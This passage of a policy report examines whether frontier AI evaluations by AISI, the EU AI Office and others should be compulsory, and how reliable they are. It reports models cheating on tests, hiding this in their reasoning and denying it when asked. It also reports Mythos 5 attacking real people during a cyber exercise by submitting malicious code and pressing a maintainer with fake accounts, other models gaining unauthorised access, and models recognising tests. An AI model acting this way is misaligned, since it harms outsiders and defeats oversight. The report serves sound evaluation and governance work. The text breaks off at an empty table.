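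OpenAI declined to comment, so it isn't publicly known whether it complied. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic withheld from AISI within a month, but neither company confirmed this.

The reversal has the weakest sourcing, because it rests on the Telegraph's report alone. Reuters got no immediate reply from the administration or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December, after the reported reversal, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. This is consistent with the report but doesn't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

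The senior official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra fit that statement only if American agencies had finished with those models first, which is possible. The policy doesn't ban AISI from testing, but it puts AISI second, which matters a great deal when time is short. Under the executive order of June 2026, the US government asks for 30 days with certain models, and a thorough AISI evaluation can take several weeks. If a developer releases its model as soon as the Americans finish, AISI has no time to test it before release.

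### How the four kinds of evaluator compare

| | AI Office | CAISI | AISI | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Article 92 | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Contract or invitation |
| Time before release | None guaranteed | None guaranteed; the June order asks for 30 days with certain models | None guaranteed; often some | Whatever the developer allows; METR has studied internal models |
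| Depth of access | API or other means, including source code; not yet used | Safeguards reduced or removed; classified testing | Safeguards off; sometimes details of how they work | From public models to employee-like access |
| Right to publish | Untested, as it has published no evaluation | Terms not public; says little about unreleased American models | Has published criticism of named models; withholds sensitive details | Depends on the contract; Anthropic redacted METR's findings |
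| If the developer refuses | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty; possible White House pressure | No penalty | No penalty |

The AI Office can punish a refusal to give access, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee the office any time with a model before release. A law would have to set a minimum testing period to fix this. In practice, agreements have given testers earlier and deeper access.

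### The case for compulsion

Supporters of compulsion argue that a developer can withdraw voluntary access when testing matters most. Mythos 5.1 comes close to proving them right. AISI, which has more experience with such models than almost any other public body, could not test it before release. The model was Anthropic's most powerful, was built for cybersecurity and life sciences, and had relaxed safeguards.

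Researchers told British MPs in July that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced models, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the House of Commons science committee gave a similar warning that week, citing the American restrictions on Anthropic's models and later limits on OpenAI's.

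People usually worry that a developer will refuse access because it fears a bad result, and the timing of Anthropic's decision might suggest this motive. On 4 August, four weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, AISI published a report on a test that went wrong. In nine of 43 attempts at a capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

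None of the reports links that incident to the decision on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's later conduct makes a link less likely. On 23 October the company published its own investigation alongside the follow-up by AISI (2026) and openly discussed the model's bad behaviour. It is more likely that Anthropic was following the US government's wishes.

That explanation weakens the case for a British law, because such a law would bind developers and not the White House. A law requiring companies to give AISI every frontier model a month before selling it in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't offer there at first. The EU's powers have a similar gap, since most of a provider's duties depend on releasing the model in the EU.

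For a model on general sale, such as Opus 5.5, the law would have helped more. A White House request has no legal force, so Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to give access. But the US government could then have used export controls, as it had in June. Anthropic would have faced two conflicting laws, and its easiest option might have been to keep the model off the British market. A legal right of access therefore helps against informal pressure or a reluctant developer, but much less against a determined US government.

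The EU has a larger market and can threaten larger fines, so a developer would find it harder to leave. The EU could still face the same conflict if the US government forbade a company to share a model already on sale in Europe.

### The case against compulsion

Opponents of mandatory access worry that developers will give a regulator only the legal minimum. For example, engineers who now explain to AISI how a safeguard works might answer only the questions they legally have to.

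A developer may give evaluators substantial access without the threat of legal force. For the test that went wrong, Anthropic let AISI use Mythos 5 without the public version's cyber safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR employee-like access by agreement.

The EU's experience gives this argument only limited support. The AI Office has legal powers but has sent only written questions, while AISI has run dozens of tests. But AISI has had three years to build its team, and the AI Office's powers are four months old. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the companies also shared too little before the office used compulsion.

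If legal powers made developers less open, AISI might have noticed a change after 2 August, when the EU's powers began. The interruption in September had a different cause, and Anthropic has since given METR more access. This is only weak evidence that legal powers don't reduce openness, because the EU has not yet forced a developer to hand over a model, and companies may become more guarded once it does.

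A legal minimum also doesn't stop a company from sharing more. Developers would still want AISI to find faults before criminals do, and a law could let AISI seek voluntary access first and compel it only if a company refuses. The Commission already does roughly this, holding informal talks before making formal demands.

A stronger objection is that the testers' own security can fail. AISI deliberately left internet access on in the test that went wrong, as was then its standard practice for cyber tests. It no longer does so by default and has improved its monitoring. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can withhold a model until the tester fixes such a problem. A law that removed this choice should require testers to meet a security standard before they receive models, especially models without safeguards.

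### The British debate

The British government moved away from a general AI law in late 2025. CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that Liz Kendall, then science secretary, had all but confirmed there would be no bill. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under this approach, a health regulator deals with a medical chatbot, and AISI supplies evidence about the model behind it.

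Pressure for a law grew in September. At an event in Parliament on 7 September, researchers and lawmakers called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). The next day the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Figueiredo reported that the government would not support the bill but left room for narrower measures against national security risks. A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

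These proposals would affect testers differently. Putting AISI on a statutory footing would not by itself give it a legal right to access any models. A licensing law could require developers to have their models tested before selling them. A ban on superintelligence would still require testing to tell whether a developer was getting close to building it.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, favours a narrow bill on frontier AI safety that leaves details such as model access and evaluation metrics to a competent authority. This approach seems the most practical basis for a right of access, because Parliament could set the duty and let AISI or a regulator update the technical terms. The bill should also cover important models that companies use internally or supply only abroad, or it would leave open the gap that Mythos 5.1 exposed. Enforcing it against a company with no staff or customers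 in Britain would still be very difficult.

AISI can't block a release, however early it gets access to a model. In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. To prevent a harm like this, a regulator would need both access to the model and the power to act on test results.

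A law could also make AISI more accountable. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the Commons business committee, which he chairs, had waited almost two months for AISI to answer its meeting request. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Ministers can also reorganise the institute without a new law. Burnham broke up the science ministry in July, and AISI moved under a new AI Taskforce that reports to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

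### Burnham's Manchester Compact

In September, Burnham announced a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Business Quarter reported that he had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

The proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

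- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement's aim of independent checks comes closest to a right of access, but it doesn't specify which experts would get access to which models, or when. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

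There is a good argument for starting internationally. The threat to AISI's access in September came from Washington, and if the Telegraph is right, diplomacy ended it faster than Parliament could have passed a law. An agreement that included the United States could prevent another interruption, which British legislation can't do alone. The administration may also accept some of the Compact. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and the White House Accord already commits six companies to hire outside auditors.

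One weakness of relying on the Manchester summit is the delay. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, and at that pace it will release several more before the summit. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could remove any promise of access it disliked. The G20 might then agree only to ask companies to cooperate with testers, which the largest ones already say they do.

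Burnham could take a narrow access bill through Parliament while Britain negotiates the Compact, and the bill would show other countries what independent checking involves. But it might annoy the White House just as Britain is asking for its support, which may be partly why he wants to wait.

### What would settle the disagreement

The best test would be the first contested use of Article 92, such as a developer objecting when the AI Office demands a model without its safeguards. The main objection to compulsion would look weak if the office got what it needed within a few weeks and the company kept cooperating with AISI and METR. It would look much stronger if the dispute spent two years in court, or if the company began sending lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. The US government's reaction would matter too, since an American order against sharing the model would test whether European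 law can overcome the problem that AISI faced.

The next restricted American model will test the voluntary approach. If AISI receives it before release, with safeguards off and enough time for a full evaluation, the events of September may have been a brief exception. If AISI again has to wait until American customers are using the model, it will be hard to argue that voluntary agreements always work.

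Outsiders can judge either result only if they know what access the testers had. If AISI and CAISI published a short notice after each major release, they should use it to report when they received the model, whether they could switch off its safeguards, and whether anyone asked them or the developer to wait. The public would then no longer have to rely on unnamed officials to learn that a model went untested.

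## Are evaluations reliable enough to be required?

Early access to a model is of little use if testing produces wrong results, and wrong results matter more once the law requires testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may release a model when it judges the risk acceptable, and test results are a large part of the evidence for that judgment. A test that misses a dangerous ability could help justify releasing the model.

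### What a test result can prove

A model's success on a test proves more about its abilities than a failure does. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it can break into at least one network of that kind, however clumsy the tester's methods were. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound on ability. It also warns that an ability may not carry over to another setting. A model that breaks into a small, undefended network may still fail against a company with a security team.

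The claim that a model cannot do something is much harder to support. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester stopped too early, wrote a poor prompt or set a task that didn't work. To be sure that the model lacks the ability, the tester would have to try everything a determined attacker might try, including techniques that nobody has invented yet. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. The argument is most convincing when a model fails even easy tasks, but frontier models now pass them.

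It is harder still to show that a model would not do something it can do. Its behavior depends on the situation, and users create far more situations than testers can. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 test runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still misbehave in up to 1% of runs. At that rate, a million tasks a day would lead to 10,000 failures a day. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

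### Computing budget

A tester can make a capable model fail by stopping it too soon. Most testers limit how many tokens a model may use, counting both what it reads and what it writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger limits than usual on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times and could keep submitting answers during each attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right.

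| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
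| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because testers already use large limits for them. The UK AI Security Institute found a larger rise of about 25% on software tasks when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The usual limit for the medical benchmark is small, but every model had levelled off within it. The size of the FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

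Part of the gain came from telling the model whether its answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points with this feedback but only 9 without it. An attacker gets this kind of feedback, because a break-in either works or fails. A high-budget score is therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker could achieve, but it overstates how useful a model would be to someone who can't check its answers.

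AISI's cyber tests showed the clearest effect. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that high limit did not show their full ability. Around 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and no model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million.

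The UK AI Security Institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This disadvantages the newest models most, because they are the ones that might complete those tasks.

The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' cyber horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller limit, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.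 If a trend like that were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

A small token budget saves money, so a provider could choose one without intending to hide a danger. A rule that required a cyber test without specifying the effort would leave much of the result up to the provider. Under the Code of Practice, testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would, but the Code doesn't specify how many tokens that takes.

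### Cheating

Cheating, by contrast, usually makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

AISI gave five models capture-the-flag tasks. A separate language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI had refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so the measured rates of cheating are minimums.

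Every model AISI tested tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports 475 runs per model. That is enough to distinguish the highest rate from the lowest, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's from GPT-5.5's. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, and AISI thinks how a developer trains its model has a large effect.

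When asked, the models did not reliably admit to trying to cheat, and they described the attempt as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

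Most of these attempts to cheat did not necessarily affect a score. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no successful cheat has inflated one. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hamin and Edelman discuss the problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, on CAISI's research blog.

For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, a score that is too high is safer than one that is too low. A provider also has good reason to look for cheating that makes its model seem more dangerous. It has less reason to look for it when a high score reflects well on the model, as on a test of whether the model can find faults in other AI systems. Careful checking takes time, which evaluators may not have just before a release.

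### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good result would mean little. In AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse because it thought it was in a test. It attacked real people during a cyber exercise and wrote in its reasoning that they were simulated characters.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers took the record of the exercise from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work. The edits indicated that the software maintainer the model was about to target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then carried on in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, the researchers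 asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when doing the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who tested Mythos 5 only with questions would have concluded that it understood the limits, and might have assumed it would respect them.

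Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The seventh model, Opus 5.5, behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. This experiment can't settle which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for users. AISI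 left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for meaningful results.

One objection to the experiment is that the maintainer in the follow-up really was simulated, so a model that attacked because it believed this was correct. The researchers reply that Mythos 5 often reached its conclusion through bad reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which human programmers use too. Some models also state that they are in a simulation during real use. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a test.

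Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A test prescribed by law would be even easier to recognise, because providers would need a description of it, and copies could end up in new models' training data.

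### Tests that run out

A test also stops being useful when models pass all of it. METR has run into this problem with its time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, then had models try them. A simple version of the curve it fits to the results is

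p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, it falls to 20% for tasks four times as long as the horizon and rises to 80% for tasks a quarter as long. METR's 50% horizons are therefore much longer than AISI's 80% horizons would be for the same model and tasks.

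In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

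METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that it had to build longer tasks because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less. The horizon is growing about tenfold a year, and at that pace it would reach about 270 hours by late 2027. To time a person on one task of that length, METR would have to pay a specialist for nearly seven working weeks, and one person's time would still be a poor estimate of the typical time.

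Paying people for longer would not solve everything. METR (2026) observed in a July note that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful as models get very good. If the model is better than the specialist, the specialist's time is little help in deciding how hard the next task should be. Much valuable work, such as choosing a research question, also has no answer that software can check, so experts have to judge it.

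When a model passes every task in a test, the result shows only that its ability is at least as high as the hardest task requires. This happened with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all twelve runs. Such a test can still show that a weaker model fails or that an open-weight model has caught up. But it can't show how far the best model is from the next dangerous ability, which a provider needs to know to set a safety margin.

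### When the test itself causes harm

To find the most a model can do, testers give it tools and switch off its safeguards, which also makes the test more dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 AISI ran seven models on an old cyber exercise and a new one to compare the two. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations on the internet.

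| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time, so the clean record does not show that each of the five was safe.

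The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not told them to avoid contacting outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes went out of scope even with the correct instructions.

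AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, stopped all related evaluations and cut internal access to the most capable models. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on a person being careful, such as a maintainer who refused to accept malicious code. AISI had already given the agents the internet connection, so they had not broken out of their isolated environment.

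The institute then announced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Staff also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by early September. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

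Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July but found the fourth, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

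After the AISI incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A legal duty to test would make that conversation more urgent, because more organisations would run powerful models without safeguards, many with less security expertise than AISI or Anthropic.

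### Should the law require flawed tests?

Some people conclude from this evidence that required tests would give false comfort. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before it let staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but it thinks control should depend mainly on releasing a model in stages, watching how it behaves and regularly reconsidering whether to allow its use.

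A law could also keep poor test methods in use. If lawmakers had copied AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens into a rule, a provider could now comply by running a test that measures a 2-hour horizon for a model capable of 14 hours. Technical standards often take years to write. If the horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and the tests in a new standard might be too easy by the time the standard took effect.

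Supporters of a duty to test reply that flawed tests still find real faults. AISI's July exercise had faulty prompts and inadequate monitoring, yet it exposed conduct the institute had never seen. A jailbreak that works in a test is a real weakness, even if the tester missed others. Tests also improve as people use them. Within months of the incident, AISI had built a new evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios to measure whether models will attack people unconnected to their task.

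But AISI made those improvements voluntarily. It employs researchers to find weaknesses in its methods, and it had an embarrassing incident to explain. A provider that wants only to meet the legal minimum has neither incentive. The EU has enforced its testing duty only since August 2026, so there is no record yet of whether it improves providers' tests.

A compulsory test of car emissions misled regulators for years. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced pollution during it. Outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring cars on the road, and from 2017 the EU required road tests for new car models. The requirement to test did lead to a better test, but only after millions of cars had gone on sale. Volkswagen's engineers installed the software on purpose, but an AI model can learn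 to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could have the same problem.

Both sides could accept a law that requires tests and makes providers fix or otherwise act on the faults they find. They disagree about what a provider may conclude when it finds none. A good result should not count as proof of safety, because the testers' budget may have been too small or the model may have detected the test. Article 55 of the AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring state-of-the-art methods without naming particular tests, and by requiring providers to keep assessing risk after release.

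Unreliable evaluations are a bigger problem for the Code of Practice when a provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's risk tiers depend mainly on what a model can do, so the provider will often have to argue that its model can't yet do something dangerous. Tests are weak evidence for that kind of claim, and the provider decides how large a safety margin to leave for what the tests missed.

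## What a standard evaluation could contain, and who could require it

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them with "standardised protocols", but nobody has yet written a protocol that providers have to follow. There is plenty of voluntary guidance, most of it from NIST (CAISI's parent agency) and a network of government testing bodies that includes CAISI and AISI.

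### NIST's guidance

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to running automated benchmarks. It is meant mainly for technical staff at AI developers, private evaluators and companies that use AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) outlines the steps. The evaluator first writes down what the results are for and which ability the test should measure. The evaluator then chooses a benchmark and notes whether it measures that ability directly or is a stand-in, as a computer security quiz is for the ability to break into a network. Next, the evaluator decides how to run the test, including whether the model may use the internet, where it might find the answers. The final report should give a margin of error and limit its conclusions to what the benchmark covers.

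In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that NIST should go further and have evaluators run every task several times and report how consistent a model is, as well as how often it succeeds. They studied 14 frontier models and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A hospital could work around the predictable failures much more easily. Consistency matters less in a test of misuse, because an attacker may be able to retry after a failure.

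NIST AI 800-4, from March 2026, surveys current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release, drawing on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. Evaluators can use it to learn from others' experience, but it does not provide a test procedure.

The newest document, draft SP 2400-801, is about uplift studies. NIST announced it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and its practices may change after comments close on 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".) In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, the design researchers use to test medicines. In these studies, participants are assigned at random to work with or without the model.

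Such trials need a lot of people. If 20% of participants succeed at a task without a model and 30% succeed with one, the evaluator needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even occasional trials could show whether a cheaper benchmark predicts how much a model helps people. If it does, the benchmark would be more useful in a rule.

### What the testing institutes agree on

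The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) are the EU and nine countries, including Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report each evaluation separately. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and say how uncertain they are. The members also want headline findings that a policymaker can understand, and tests in different languages, because safeguards may work less well in some.

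Countries can agree on evaluation methods without agreeing on politics. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Those aims have little effect on how members calculate a margin of error, but they could matter a great deal if the Network tried to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

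NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), finished in July, turns the principles into instructions for private evaluators. Before getting access to a model, the evaluator plans the experiments, drafts the report and has both approved. The evaluator then does small trial runs to catch bugs before the test uses much computing power. The evaluator should also compare early scores with published ones, because a hosting company may be running a compressed copy of the model that performs worse than the original. Afterwards the evaluator keeps the full logs, with the model version, the code version and every setting. If an AI model graded the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

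These instructions cover automated tests of what a model can do. They leave out safeguard tests, uplift studies and tests of a model's tendencies, and they only partly cover agents, although NAAIMES thinks many of the practices apply to agents too. The Network has therefore agreed most on the tests that are easiest to run, and less on tests of agents, whose capabilities worry governments most. After the members met in Seoul in July, they planned to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

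Shared software has produced as much standardisation as any document. AISI made its testing software, Inspect, public in May 2024, and a companion library has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research gave up its own system after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. CAISI also runs its evaluations on it, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. When two institutes use the same software, each can rerun the other's tests with little extra work, but both are exposed to any bug in it.

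A new evaluator needs more than testing software. AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in summer 2026, covers the equipment in five layers. Besides the testing software, it explains how to isolate dangerous tests, record and pay for calls to model providers, set up a platform for researchers, and host very large open-weight models.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a regulator requires extra protections for any model that can solve more than 55% of a certain kind of cyber task, and a model solves 60 out of 100. If the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is

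margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. Here the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,025 tasks.

A rule based on a threshold therefore has to specify whether the regulator must prove that a model is over the threshold or the provider must prove that it is under. With 100 tasks, a regulator can show that a model is above 55% only if the model scores at least 65%, and a provider can show that it is below 55% only if it scores 45% or less. The burden of proof should fall on the provider, because the provider then has a reason to run a large test. If the burden fell on the regulator, the provider would gain by running a small, uninformative one.

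The formula assumes that success on one task doesn't make success on another more likely, which is often untrue of benchmarks. Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, with each group built on the same piece of software, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The margin grows from 9.6 to 16.6 points, about what it would be with 33 independent tasks.

The right margin also depends on what the score measures. AI 800-3, which NIST published in February 2026, separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy as its performance on the wider class of similar questions.

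The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine that a model always solves half of the 100 tasks, and solves each of the others on one attempt in five. Its average success rate is 60%, with these margins of error:

| Attempts per task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.5 points | ±9.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±8.0 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±7.9 points |

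Extra attempts at the same tasks soon stop narrowing the margin of error for the wider class of tasks, because the uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains. A developer checking whether an update made a model worse can use the narrower margin, which covers only the tasks in the benchmark. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs the margin for the wider class, because real attackers will target networks that aren't in the benchmark.

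NIST also tested a statistical method similar to the one CAISI uses to rank Chinese models. Applied to 22 models and three well-known benchmarks, the method gave similar scores for the wider class of questions, with narrower margins of error. It relies on more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. It can also reveal odd questions. On a graduate-level science test, the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models.

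As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, giving it a margin of error of roughly 17 to 22 points. NAAIMES acknowledges that this split is a rule of thumb and that someone with a very large set of tasks doesn't need to use most of them for tuning. A legal standard should instead set a minimum number of tasks for the final score.

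Running 1,025 tasks would cost less than writing them. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs was $168. At that price, one attempt at each task would cost about $172,000, which any frontier developer can afford. But if each task took a specialist a week to write and check, the full set would take about 20 years of work. Governments could save a lot by sharing that work.

### A specimen cyber evaluation

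The table below shows what a specification for one test could contain. The test is for a hypothetical rule that applies when a model can solve more than 55% of a class of cyber tasks. The numbers are illustrative. The last column shows how far the published guidance agrees on each item.

| Item | Specimen requirement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
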